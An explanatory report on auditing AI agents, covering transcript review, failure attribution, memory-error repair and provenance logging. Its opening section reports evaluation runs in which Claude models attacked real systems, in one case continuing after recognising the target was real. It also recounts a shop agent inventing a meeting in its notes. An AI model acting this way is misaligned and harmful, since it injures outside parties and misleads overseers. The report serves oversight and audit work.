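In all three, Claude had to capture a flag on another machine, much like OpenAI's agents in ExploitGym. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the environments, had misunderstood each other.

In the most serious incident, which involved four runs of Claude Opus 4.7, the invented target company had the same name as a real website. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated company, it attacked the real one, took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a single run of another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the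 third incident, also a single run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The logs had recorded these events. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued anyway. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if it were on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Only the research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. A person who read any of these transcripts carefully would probably have noticed the problem, but nobody did for up to three months.

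Anthropic gives several reasons why the attacks went unnoticed. Nobody had properly checked the environments' internet connections before the tests. Nobody monitored the logs in real time, and both companies could have reviewed the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly afterwards. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed the attacks either. A capture-the-flag score would not have revealed the attacks, because it only shows whether the model found the flag.

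Occasional spot checks would almost certainly have missed the incidents too. The three incidents took place in six of the 141,006 runs, or one in 23,501. If Anthropic's staff had read 1,000 transcripts at random, they would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. For a 95% chance, they would have had to read about 55,000. The US standards body NIST also warns that spot checks can miss cheating in tests, and recommends using AI tools to search the transcripts.

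The review found three incidents, but there may have been more. Anthropic's post doesn't include the search tool's error rate or an estimate of missed cases. Anthropic also decided which runs could have had internet access, and it had already been wrong about this in the tests where the incidents occurred. It planned to give METR access to all the transcripts for an independent review, which could check both points.

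Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The false statement in the prompt supports this description for much of what happened, but it excuses Opus 4.7 less, because that model continued after recognising that a system was real. A later disclosure described Anthropic's response. According to an AI-generated summary in an incident database, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the company temporarily halted training, strengthened its security procedures and reorganised some of its work.

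### How well AI systems find the step that went wrong

Once a search has found a bad run, an auditor needs to know where the run went wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task as naming, from the transcript of a failed run, the earliest step whose error caused the failure. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the system names that step. Agent accuracy is the share in which the step it names belongs to the right agent.

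Suppose a search agent misreads a web page at step 6, and the system attributes the error to step 14, where the same agent was acting again. That answer counts as correct for agent accuracy but not for step accuracy. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also uses a more lenient step accuracy, which accepts answers within a fixed number of steps of the true one. With a tolerance of five steps, step 14 would still be wrong.

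The first measurements date from 2025. Who&When is a dataset of 184 failed runs by groups of agents. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) explains that all of the runs used GPT-4o. In the original tests, the best method for identifying the agent at fault was right in 53.5% of runs, and the best method for identifying the step was right in only 14.2%. TRAIL contains 148 transcripts, many with several errors, and is used to test whether a system can identify the location and type of each error. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

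Newer methods have improved on this. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) reported results for EMFA, a method that follows how an error spreads from one step to the next. EMFA had the best step accuracy of the methods compared on both parts of Who&When, the automatically generated systems and the hand-built ones. But step accuracy was markedly lower than agent accuracy for every method, and EMFA was worse at naming the right agent in some of the longer runs.

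The distance between a wrong answer and the actual error also matters to an auditor. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) measured this for a method called AgentLocate, running on a small model. In the automatically generated part of Who&When, the method came within two steps of the error in 28 cases, so a person would have very little to read. In the hand-built part, many of the answers from the methods tested were more than 30 steps away, and an auditor who read only the steps around such an answer would miss the error.

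These tests provide little evidence about some of the situations that auditors face. Every run in Who&When failed, so the dataset can't be used to measure how often a system would blame a harmless step in a successful run. GPT-4o is also an old model, and current agents often work for much longer. Calling a step decisive means claiming that the run would have succeeded without the error, and even a careful human reader can only guess at this unless someone corrects the step and reruns the agent from there. At present, these systems are more useful for finding where to start reading than for assigning responsibility.

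### A procedure for reviewing logs

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, measured how many faults an automated search misses. They wrote instructions for finding four kinds of fault and had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 apply them to transcripts from several benchmarks. People then graded samples of both the flagged and the unflagged transcripts. The table shows the estimated share of faults that each model found, and the share that at least one of them found.

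| Fault in the test | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.6 | At least one (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can see the answer | 70% | 42% | 75% (63% to 88%) |
| Unclear instructions about the answer's form | 25% | 45% | 61% (40% to 89%) |
| The answer is easy to guess | 93% | 44% | 93% (79% to 100%) |
| Broken tools | 74% | 17% | 78% (45% to 100%) |

Using both models helped most where they found different faults, but it also produced more false alarms. The two models together correctly cleared 83% of the transcripts that had no broken tool. If 50 of 1,000 transcripts had a broken tool, the models would find 39 of them but also flag about 160 of the other 950, so only about one flag in five would be correct. The true detection rates may be lower than those in the table, because the graders could see the models' verdicts and may have missed the same faults the models did.

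These results support a procedure that combines machine search with two kinds of human reading. For example, an evaluator with 10,000 transcripts of passed and failed tests first writes down exactly what counts as a fault. As Kirgis and colleagues advise, the evaluator also makes sure that the transcripts contain everything needed to judge it, including the agent's full instructions. Two models from different companies then search all the transcripts, and the evaluator keeps everything that either model flags. Neither should be the model under test, because METR's analysis agents often judged agents running on the same model too leniently.

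Suppose the search flags 500 transcripts. People read 100 of these at random and find that 60 contain a real fault, which suggests about 300 among the 500. They also read 300 of the 9,500 unflagged transcripts, mixed in with the others so that they do not know which is which. If 3 of these 300 contain a fault, the number of missed cases is:

estimated missed cases = unflagged transcripts × faults in sample / sample size = 9,500 × 3 / 300 = 95

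The total is then about 395, and the search found 300 of them, or 76%. The evaluator should publish this estimate with its uncertainty, which is large. The Wilson interval for 3 in 300 runs from about 0.3% to 2.9%, so the search may have missed between 32 and 275 faults, and found anywhere from about half to 90% of all the faults. Others can judge the result only if the evaluator also publishes the criteria, the number of transcripts searched and read, and the scores before and after any correction.

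The sample may also contain no faults at all. If *r* is the rate of faults that the evaluator wants to rule out and *s* is the share of faults that a reader notices, the number of random transcripts needed for 95% confidence is:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r × s)

Ruling out a rate of 5% or more requires an *n* of about 74 with people who notice 80% of faults, and about 119 with a machine that detects half. Mohl and colleagues give almost the same figures, 75 and 120.

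Reading randomly chosen transcripts is much less informative about very rare events. If Anthropic's staff had read 3,000 unflagged runs and found nothing, there could still have been about 140 missed cases among the 141,000, even if the readers overlooked nothing. An evaluator can learn more by planting known cases among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds, although this only tests for the kinds of fault that someone has thought of. For break-ins like Anthropic's, checking the transcripts against the network logs would be better still, because a connection from a sealed environment to the internet is suspicious regardless of what is in the transcript.

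## Errors in agents' stored memory and how they are repaired

An agent reads its own notes to decide what to do next, whereas people reread transcripts to find out what went wrong in a finished run. A wrong note can therefore influence the agent's actions before any auditor sees it. In spring 2025, an agent that ran a small shop wrote an entry about a meeting that never took place.

### The meeting in the shopkeeper's notes

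Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI agent ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was a version of Claude. Anthropic conducted the experiment with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems. Claudius ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers. The shop's full history was too long for Claudius's context, so the agent had a tool for saving notes, such as the current balance.

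On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee called Sarah, who did not exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that a language model cannot do this, it sent several emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its notes then described a meeting in which those staff told Claudius that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke.

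Anthropic states that no such meeting took place, and it was in a good position to know because the other supposed attendees were its own staff. Claudius told employees the story to explain its behaviour, then went back to running the shop normally.

The entry did no obvious harm, and the April Fool's story may even have helped end the confusion, though Anthropic wrote that it was not clear why the episode happened or how the agent recovered. But an invented meeting looks the same in the notes as a real one, so if an employee had later asked Claudius whether anyone had tampered with it, the agent could have looked up the entry and answered yes.

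### How agent memory works and where it fails

Most memory systems work in five steps. In the email task, for example, an agent tells customer 2041 about a €40 refund. In the extraction step, a model reads the conversation and picks out what seems worth keeping, such as the amount. The system then stores this as a short record, and may delete old records to save space. When new information arrives, it updates the records on the same subject, for example by merging two of them. If someone asks about the refund weeks later, the system retrieves the few records that seem most relevant. The model then answers from those records, usually without seeing the original conversation.

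Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MEMTRACE*, define one type of error for each step.

| Step | Error type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract | Extraction error | The fact never enters memory | The record leaves out the amount |
| Store | Deletion error | The system deletes a record that held the fact | The refund record disappears in a clear-out |
| Update | Update error | A later change removes or damages the fact | A merge with another refund turns €40 into €400 |
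| Retrieve | Retrieval error | Memory holds the fact, but the search does not return it | The search returns ten records about other refunds |
| Answer | Response error | The model has the fact and still answers wrongly | The model reads "€40" and answers "€400" |

All five types describe how a true fact can get lost or damaged before it reaches the answer. The entry about the security meeting doesn't fit any of them, because there was no true fact to lose or damage. Deng and colleagues also left out questions that the conversations could not answer. Such questions ("What did the security staff tell you at the meeting?") are the most likely to expose an invented memory, so the results provide little evidence about fabrication.

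### Wrong answers that are not memory faults

A wrong answer in a memory test does not always mean the memory is wrong. Deng and colleagues gave four memory systems simulated conversations from three public datasets and collected 1,514 answers that an automatic judge had marked as wrong. Annotators reviewed these in random order until they had found 40 genuine failures for each system, or 160 in total. Three people labelled each case independently, and the annotators discussed any case without a majority label until they agreed.

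They found that 70 of the 230 supposed failures (about 30%) were due to faults in the measurement rather than in the system. In 67 of these, the annotation was wrong because either the conversation did not support the reference answer or the question lacked sufficient evidence. In the other three, the judge had rejected an acceptable answer, typically because it was wordy or not specific enough.

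Separating these cases matters for repair. If the reference answer mistakenly gives the refund as €400 and the system correctly answers €40, anyone who edits the memory to produce the expected answer replaces a true entry with a false one. The annotators looked only at answers marked as wrong, so their work doesn't measure how often the judge accepted a wrong answer.

The genuine failures differed between systems. Retrieval errors were frequent in all three systems that search their memory, partly because each search returned only ten records. Mem0, which uses a model to extract and update its records, also lost facts in those two steps. An automatically written report on its failures mentions updates that gave a record a new date without changing its content. The annotators found no deletion errors, but this is weak evidence that deletion is safe, because only Mem0 can delete records, deletions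 made up about 1% of its changes, and the datasets rarely test deletion.

### Tracing a wrong answer back to its step

Finding the step that failed is harder in a memory system than in a single run, because the mistake may have happened many conversations earlier. As in the tests on failed runs, the aim is to identify the earliest decisive error. Deng and colleagues assume that without this error, every later operation would have worked perfectly.

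An ordinary log lists operations in the order they happened, but it does not show that the record retrieved today is the one that a merge changed in March. The researchers therefore added statements to each system's code that record which data went into and came out of each operation. These records form a graph with an average of about 2,260 nodes. An AI agent starts from the messages most likely to contain the needed fact and follows the fact forward through the graph until it finds the operation that lost it.

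The researchers compared this method with two others, using GPT-5.4 for all three. One reads the last 600,000 tokens of the log as plain text. The other searches descriptions of the operations by keyword.

| Method | Names the right type of error | Names the right operation |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the plain log | 51.9% | 18.8% |
| Keyword search | 53.8% | 46.3% |
| Following the graph | 54.4% | 38.1% |

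Reading the plain log works badly because the cut removes many early operations, so the model tends to attribute errors to retrieval or the answer. Following the graph works much better, but keyword search finds the right operation more often overall. The graph method has a small lead over keyword search on Mem0 (59% against 55%), where more errors arise while the system builds its memory. On EverMemOS, which has a more complicated search, the graph method finds the right operation in only 7.5% of cases, against 35% for keyword search.

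These figures may be better than an operator could expect in practice, because all the methods receive the correct answer, which an operator investigating a complaint may not have. The annotators could also see a preliminary attribution program's suggestions while they worked, which may have influenced the labels treated as correct. If the graph method also receives the messages that contain the evidence and a short description of the system, it finds the right operation in 58% of cases. That test excluded the system that keeps the whole conversation as a single record.

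Even imperfect attribution can help repair a memory system. Deng and colleagues used it to choose which of Mem0's instructions to rewrite, and after three rounds its score on one dataset had risen from 59.1% to 66.7%. When they rewrote the instructions without attribution, the score fell to 44.7%. This kind of repair prevents future errors, but it does not correct the wrong records already in memory.

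### What a planted error does

Counting failures shows where errors occur, but not how much damage a particular wrong record causes. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) measured this damage by planting errors. It studied assistants that remember text and images across several conversations, and divided memory into four steps: writing, updating, retrieving and answering.

They first examined natural failures. A system running on a small, four-billion-parameter model answered 467 of 1,711 questions wrongly. The researchers replaced the output of each step with a correct one and checked whether this made the answer correct. They could trace 394 of the failures, and 62% of these had begun before the answer: 34% in retrieval, 18% in writing and 10% in updating.

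A larger model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, made the planted errors. The test used questions that the system had answered correctly and whose evidence came from at most three turns of the conversation. The model rewrote the records of those turns, either removing the needed fact (an omission) or inserting a plausible wrong value (a distortion). The system then carried the altered records through every later update to the end of the conversation and answered the question again.

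A model's answers can change whenever its input changes, even if all the facts stay the same. The researchers therefore repeated each run with a control edit, which usually only changed the order of the sentences in the same records. The effect of an error is the difference between the two runs:

excess failure rate = share of wrong answers after the error − share of wrong answers after the control edit

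| Planted error | Cases | Still in memory at the end | Wrong after the error | Wrong after the control | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | 133 | 80% | 45% | 2% | 43 (35 to 53) |
| Omission | 130 | 65% | 28% | 3% | 25 (19 to 34) |
| Loss of a fact visible only in an image | 12 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50 (25 to 75) |
| Wrong description of an image | 12 | 17% | 33% | 0% | 33 (0 to 59) |
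| Loss of a fact in an update | 11 | 73% | 45% | 0% | 45 (17 to 80) |

Distortions did more damage than omissions, because a model may notice a gap or fill it from another record, while a distortion gives it a specific error to repeat. When a distortion led to a wrong answer, the model cited the altered record as its evidence in 97% of cases, so a user who asked for the source would usually have received a record that supported the wrong answer.

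The results for distortions and omissions are fairly solid. The researchers restored only the planted fact in 267 cases with wrong answers, and 209 answers became correct again. Another 55 were chance changes or also occurred with the control edit, and three stayed wrong. The other three rows are based on only 11 or 12 cases each, so their true effects could be much smaller or larger. The same model ran the memory, planted the errors and judged the answers, so it may have missed some mistakes in all three roles.

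The researchers also tested two retrieval errors, which leave the memory unchanged. In the first test, which had no control, they pushed the needed records too far down the search results for the model to see, and it answered 45% of 289 questions wrongly. In the second, adding two misleading records while keeping the right ones did not change the error rate, which was 8% in both the test and its control (320 cases).

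### Keeping the source beside the summary

Memory errors did much more damage when the assistant had no other evidence for the same fact. For the 75 distortions without such evidence, the failure rate rose from 3% to 71%. For the 58 where other records or saved images still supported the right answer, it rose from 2% to 12%. For omissions, the rate rose by 59 percentage points without other evidence and by 5 points with it.

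This suggests that an agent should keep the original message or image next to its summary, but it does not test that idea directly. Jiang and colleagues sorted the cases by asking the question again immediately after planting the error, rather than by adding sources to some memories and withholding them from others. If the system still answered correctly, they counted the case as having other evidence. The comparison is partly circular because the system had already answered every question in that group correctly once despite the error. It shows that the system usually continued to do so during the rest of the conversation.

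In these cases, the other evidence was among the records or images that the system showed the model. A source in an archive that the search never reaches would not have protected the answer.

An archived source would still be useful for repair. In one of the planted omissions, a record stated that a warehouse near an airport could cut delivery times "by a significant amount". The original message gave the figure as 20–40%. The system could not have recovered the figure from the record alone, but it went back to the message, rewrote the record and answered correctly.

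Requiring entries to link to their sources can also expose invented ones. Claudius's note about the security meeting could not have linked to an invitation, an email or a message from the people who supposedly attended. If the shop's software had required a source for every note about a conversation, the missing link would have been a warning, though not proof that the meeting was invented, since some real meetings leave no written record.

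### Repairing memory without knowing the right answer

MemDoctor, the repair method that gives the paper its name, has the model that built the memory diagnose its own mistakes. The model first lists the facts that a question requires, up to four. It then works backwards:

1. If the records it used contain all the facts but support a different answer, it answers again.
2. If a fact is in a record further down the search results, it retrieves that record.
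3. If an earlier version of a record held the fact, it rebuilds the record.
4. If the fact is in none of these places, it rewrites the record from the original conversation.

The software accepts a diagnosis only if it can find the cited evidence in memory. This rule is necessary because models tend to attribute failures to the last step. An earlier version that made its diagnosis in a single pass attributed 74% of failures to the answering step.

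With up to three rounds of repair, the small system's score on the 1,711 questions rose from 72.7% to 75.6%. Repair corrected 94 of the 467 wrong answers but made 44 of the 1,244 correct ones wrong. A system that keeps searching for a missing fact will sometimes invent one, and the score fell by 4.3 points on questions about things the conversation had never mentioned, where the correct response is to say so.

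On a second test with 195 questions, the score rose from 51.8% to 55.4%. The method corrected ten answers and spoiled three. If repairs were as likely to spoil an answer as to correct it, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 9% of the time, so the second test adds little evidence. The researchers also attached MemDoctor to two existing memory systems and compared it with Reflexion, a simpler method in which the model reconsiders its answer without looking for the faulty step. MemDoctor did better in three of the four comparisons, and Reflexion scored half a point higher in the fourth.

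Distortions are the hardest errors for this method. Without outside information, the model found nothing wrong in two thirds of the cases with a planted distortion, because the record supported the answer. In a separate test on 247 failures caused by planted errors, the researchers told the model after each round whether its answer was wrong. Within five rounds, it identified the faulty step in 67% of cases and recovered the right answer in 62%. When the error was an omission, it located the error in 68% of cases but recovered the right answer in only 30%.

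If a memory contains the same false value everywhere, checking it for internal consistency will not reveal the error. Jiang and colleagues conclude that finding such errors probably requires a signal from outside the memory. In the email task, the payment service's log could provide that signal.

### How long an error lasts in a conversation

An agent's wrong statement can affect its later answers in two ways. Suppose the agent wrongly tells Dana that the refund was €400. The agent may save this figure in its memory. Dana may also believe it and ask, "Why did we pay €400?", which puts the error back into the conversation even if the memory is correct.

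Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, separated these two routes. They constructed 144 conversations of 15 turns each, had the assistant make a mistake in the third turn, and followed it for the other 12. Each conversation ran in four versions: the error entered the memory, the user's next question, both or neither. A larger model played the user. The effect of each route is a simple difference between the shares of answers that contain the error:

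total effect = both − neither

memory effect = memory only − neither

question effect = question only − neither

interaction = total effect − memory effect − question effect

Suppose, using invented figures, that the error appears in 2% of answers when it entered neither route, 40% when it entered only the memory, 15% when it entered only the question and 45% when it entered both. The total effect is then 43 points, the memory effect 38 and the question effect 13. The interaction is −8, which means the two routes overlap. If the memory has already produced the wrong answer, a misleading question cannot make it any more wrong. In the actual results, the interaction was also mostly negative or close to zero.

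The error's effect on ordinary conversation soon faded. Between the first and twelfth turns after the error, the total effect on the assistant's answers fell from 58 points to 4 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 64 to 7 with OLMo3-7B-Instruct. When the researchers asked directly about the fact in the first turn, the effect was larger, at 94 points for Qwen and 77 for OLMo, and it lasted longer. An error can therefore seem to have gone only because nobody is talking about the subject, and a person has to ask about it or inspect the memory to find out whether it is still there.

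How long the error lasted depended heavily on the design of the memory. The error gradually faded when the system kept rewriting a single summary, but it stayed when the system saved each exchange as a separate entry. Repeated rewriting can also lose true facts, so fading is not necessarily better. A separate entry lasts longer, but a person can find and remove it.

The researchers then tried to repair the damage before the third turn after the error, using the Qwen model and the rewritten summary. They restored the conversation, the memory or both, then asked about the fact and measured how much of the error's effect remained.

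| What they restored | Average remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.8 points | – |
| The conversation only | 12.9 points | 27.5% |
| The memory only | 5.3 points | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.3 points | 98.3% |

Restoring the memory helped far more than restoring the conversation, which fits the finding that memory was the stronger route. The 98.3% is less impressive than it looks, because returning both the memory and the conversation to a state without the error leaves almost no trace of it. The researchers had a clean copy to restore because they had also run each conversation without the error. An operator has no such copy and must work out which parts of the memory the error has affected.

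The experiment measures what happens after an error enters memory, but not how often that happens. Xiao and colleagues kept only the cases in which the system had saved the error, 125 for one of the two small models tested and 120 for the other. When a different model re-judged all 35,280 results, it found fewer errors overall, but the effects still faded and memory was still the stronger route.

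### How wrong entries produce new ones

Agents that work on many tasks often store general rules drawn from their past runs as well as facts, and a wrong rule can produce further wrong rules. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes from one run that an email needs no approval once the date of birth has been removed, and saves this as a rule. In the next ten runs it follows the rule and skips the approval. The emails go out, so the transcripts look like successes. When the agent later reviews those transcripts for lessons, it may arrive at the same rule again, even if it can no longer see the first version.

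Deleting the first wrong rule may therefore not be enough, since this changes neither the ten transcripts nor any rule that the agent has already drawn from them. Wang and colleagues describe this formally, with *D* as the set of stored entries that descend from the wrong one and *R* as the set of entries that someone deletes. The entries in *D* that are not in *R* remain, so deleting only the original entry leaves all of *D* in place.

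They also break down the probability that a new wrong entry arises in this way and stays in memory:

probability = q × α × η

Here *q* is the probability that the material for a new entry includes a run in which the agent was given a wrong entry, α is the probability that the new entry is then wrong too, and η is the probability that the system keeps it. With invented values of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, the product is 0.108, so about one new entry in nine would be a wrong descendant that stays. A repair can make *q* zero by leaving out all runs that used a wrong entry, or make η zero by rejecting every new entry that is wrong. The second option requires someone to recognise the wrong entries, and the difficulty of doing so is often the original problem.

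Wang and colleagues tested an agent that stores the transcripts and results of its past runs instead of rules. For each new task, it can write guidance based on the most relevant runs, and it discards that guidance afterwards. They compared it with agents that store transcripts, rules or both, using three models and three simulated environments: household chores described in text, online shopping and simple science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of practice, and the researchers repeated every experiment three times.

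The agent with temporary guidance succeeded in 59.9% of new tasks on average. Storing only transcripts gave 53.5%, storing only rules 49.0% and storing both 49.3%. The researchers also ran their own design in two versions that differed in whether the agent kept its guidance:

| Model and environment | Guidance thrown away | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household chores | 54.7% | 26.7% |
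| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household chores | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

These results show that stored guidance can do harm, especially with the weaker model, but they do not show that error reproduction caused the harm. The guidance may also have been too general, or it may have taken up space that better examples could have used. Wang and colleagues did find associations between earlier rules and later ones, which they describe as consistent with error reproduction. However, they classified a rule as faulty if it was associated with failure in later tasks, which can happen because the agent used the rule on harder tasks.

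The title also overstates the results. Even the agents that stored only rules did better than a basic agent without any memory, which averaged 40.6% across the same nine combinations of model and environment. Llama-4-Scout with stored guidance did slightly worse than the basic agent on household chores (26.7% against 29.3%), but the difference is well within the variation between repeated runs.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that throwing guidance away does not break the cycle completely, because the agent still keeps the transcripts of runs in which it followed bad advice and may draw the same advice from them again.

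### Deleting a note and following its links

Suppose the shop in the email task paid customer 2041 the correct €40 in October, but the agent recorded the refund as €400 in its note. The agent then uses the note to write two summaries. In the first, a customer profile, it records that customer 2041 has used up the yearly refund limit of €300. In the second, a monthly summary, it records total refunds of €1,360 instead of the correct €1,000. In November, the customer asks for €25 back for a broken cup. The agent reads the profile and refuses.

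An employee who notices that the note is wrong can either delete it or follow the links from it to everything that depends on it. Those links exist only if the system has recorded which entries the agent used for each summary and action, a kind of provenance record.

| Item | After deleting only the note | After following the links |
|---|---|---|
| Note: refund of €400 | Gone | Replaced by €40, from the payment record |
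| Profile: limit used up | Still wrong | Rebuilt: €40 of €300 used |
| Monthly summary: €1,360 | Still wrong | Rebuilt: €1,000 |
| Refusal of the €25 refund | Still stands | The shop reviews the case and pays |

Deleting the note corrects one of the four items and makes the others harder to find. A search for "€400" would not have found either summary, because neither contains that figure. Without the note, nobody can see why the profile is wrong, so the employee should keep a copy of it in a log for auditors. The employee can then correct the profile entry and rebuild the summaries from the payment record.

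The transcript of the November refusal also contains the statement that the customer had reached the limit. If the agent later uses this transcript to update the profile, the error will return in the way Wang and colleagues describe. The system should leave the transcript out when it writes new summaries, but auditors should keep access to it.

Following links leads to a dependent item only if the system recorded every link on the way to it, so items at the end of longer chains are more likely to be missed. The example has three links, one from the note to each of the two summaries and one from the profile to the refusal. If the system records each link with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, the employee has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of reaching the refusal and about a 73% chance (0.9³) of reaching all three dependent items.

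The links can also lead to too many items. They show that the agent retrieved an entry, but not that the entry changed what the agent did. The agent might have retrieved the incorrect note in 60 runs, of which only five would have turned out differently without it. An operator could rerun all 60 with the corrected note and compare the results. The comparison would need a control like the one in MemDoctor, because some results change by chance. Deng and colleagues warn that replaying a long history after every correction is too expensive, so an operator might start with the runs that led to payments, refusals or messages to customers.

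No experiment in these four papers tests this kind of repair from beginning to end. MemDoctor discards each repair before the next question, so Jiang and colleagues could not measure whether a corrected record helps later or whether repairs introduce new errors over time. Xiao and colleagues restored a whole memory at once instead of tracing what depended on the error. Three of the four papers use conversations followed by questions, and the fourth uses simulated tasks, so there is little evidence about agents that handle real money or run for months. Jiang and colleagues also planted only one error at a time, in places where they knew the truth. Real memories may contain several errors that support each other. Attackers can also plant false memories, which persist and influence later answers and plans as other errors do.

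Repairing the memory does not fix every consequence of the error. Rebuilding the profile does not give the customer €25, and if the agent has already emailed the monthly total to an accountant, someone has to send a correction. The audit log should still show that the agent refused the refund in November, with an amendment that explains why the refusal was wrong.

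## Logs that record provenance and reveal alteration

An employee can trace the effects of a wrong memory entry only if the system recorded which later entries and actions used it and nobody has changed that record since. A log can record provenance (where each item came from), be tamper-evident, or both. Tamper-evident logs make later changes detectable but don't necessarily prevent them.

### Recording where an email came from

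The World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, publishes a general model of provenance called PROV. *PROV-DM* defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which others can use to judge its quality or reliability. An entity is a thing, such as a draft email. An activity happens over a period of time and uses, changes or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. The term is broader here than in "AI agent". The documentation of prov, a Python library for the model, gives a person, an organisation and a piece of software as examples.

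Links between these items can record that an activity *used* one entity, that another entity *was generated by* the activity, and that the activity *was associated with* an agent. A link can also record that one agent *acted on behalf of* a second agent, in which case, according to W3C, the second agent keeps some responsibility for the outcome.

PROV has no specific types for a prompt or a model's answer. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It treats prompts, responses and decisions as entities, and model calls and tool runs as activities. Each model call uses a prompt and a model, and generates a response. The system also records the model's name, provider and settings. Each tool run is linked to every model call that informed it. The AI agent is one type of PROV agent, and the responses and decisions are linked to it.

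For the email to customer 2041, such a record would look like this:

| Time | Activity | Used | Generated | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Database query | Dana's instruction | Copy of the customer's record | AI agent, on behalf of Dana |
| 10:03 | Model call | Prompt with the instruction and the record | First draft | AI agent, on behalf of Dana |
| 10:04 | Attempt to send | First draft | Refusal because of the date of birth | AI agent and mail filter |
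| 10:05 | Model call | Prompt with the first draft and the refusal | Second draft | AI agent, on behalf of Dana |
| 10:07 | Approval | Second draft | Approval | Supervisor |
| 10:08 | Sending | Second draft and approval | Sent email | AI agent, on behalf of Dana |

An auditor can start from the sent email and follow the links back through the second draft, the refusal and the first draft to the customer's record. Dana's may be the only name in the mail service's log, because the agent used her account, but the graph shows that the agent acted for her. It also shows that the supervisor approved the second draft and not the first. If the customer's record was wrong, an employee can follow the links forwards to every draft that used it.

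Souza and colleagues intend their extension for any workflow with AI agents. Their test case was a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. For each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of several control settings, a program scores them, and an agent running on GPT-4o chooses one. The agent takes its earlier choices into account, so one mistake can affect many later layers. The graph can show which inputs led to a choice, which prompt and response produced it if it was surprising, and which later layers the choice affected.

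The preliminary evaluation used a workflow that imitates the printing process, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. The researchers demonstrated five kinds of query but did not measure how often the graph was complete or how much overhead the recording added. One query returns "the reasoning behind the decision", but this is only the model's response, which may leave out what caused the choice.

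### Why the records need a shared identifier

The table above combines records from several systems, so someone has to work out which entries belong together. Dana's instruction is in the shop's chat program, the model calls are in the transcript, the refusal is in the filter's log, and the sending is in the mail service's log.

Matching the services' entries is easy if they share an identifier. When Dana makes her request, the shop's software assigns the task a number, such as 7315, and attaches it to every call the agent makes. Each service stores that number with its own entry. Each tool call also needs its own number, because one task may involve several emails.

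If log entries have no identifiers, an auditor has to match them by time. Suppose two agents are working on different tasks for Dana, and both email customer 2041 within a few seconds. The mail service holds the first email for a virus scan, so the second leaves before it. The auditor then links each email to the wrong task, and may conclude that a supervisor approved an email that nobody had checked.

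Such confusion is common on a busy account. If other emails leave at random at an average rate of *r* per minute, and the auditor has to search a period of *w* minutes because of delays and inaccurate clocks, then:

probability of at least one other candidate = 1 − e^(−r × w)

With two other emails a minute and an uncertainty of 30 seconds in either direction, *w* is 1 and the probability of a second candidate is 1 − e⁻², or about 86%. Even with times accurate to within one second either way, about 6% of the emails have a second candidate.

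Exact times would establish only the order of events. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, acknowledge that an audit trail can verify a sequence without showing that one event caused another. A shared identifier does not prove causation either, but it shows which events belong to the same task. The agents should not be able to control the software that issues it, since in the Hugging Face case any agent could post on the message board under any name.

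The systems also have to agree on what an identifier refers to. Suppose the shop's rules treat all drafts of a message as the same email, but the mail software assigns a new number after every edit. An auditor who searches for the approval under the first draft's number will find nothing, although every entry is correct. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) shows that such a mismatch need not cause any contradiction or gap in the records. Case proposes comparing the records that the rules group as the same thing with those that the software groups as the same thing. One pair that the rules join and the software separates proves a mismatch.

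### The five dimensions of auditability

A graph like the one for the email is useful only if it contains what the auditor needs. Nian and colleagues derive five requirements from the parts of an audit verdict: what the system did, in what context, whether it complied with the rule, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence.

| Dimension | The auditor's question | A failure in the email task |
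|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a database query but not whose record it returned |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log leaves out the refusal and the second attempt |
| Policy checkability | Can the auditor tell whether the agent followed the rule? | The log has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the agent but not Dana, who gave it the task |
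| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Anyone with access to the disk can edit the log unnoticed |

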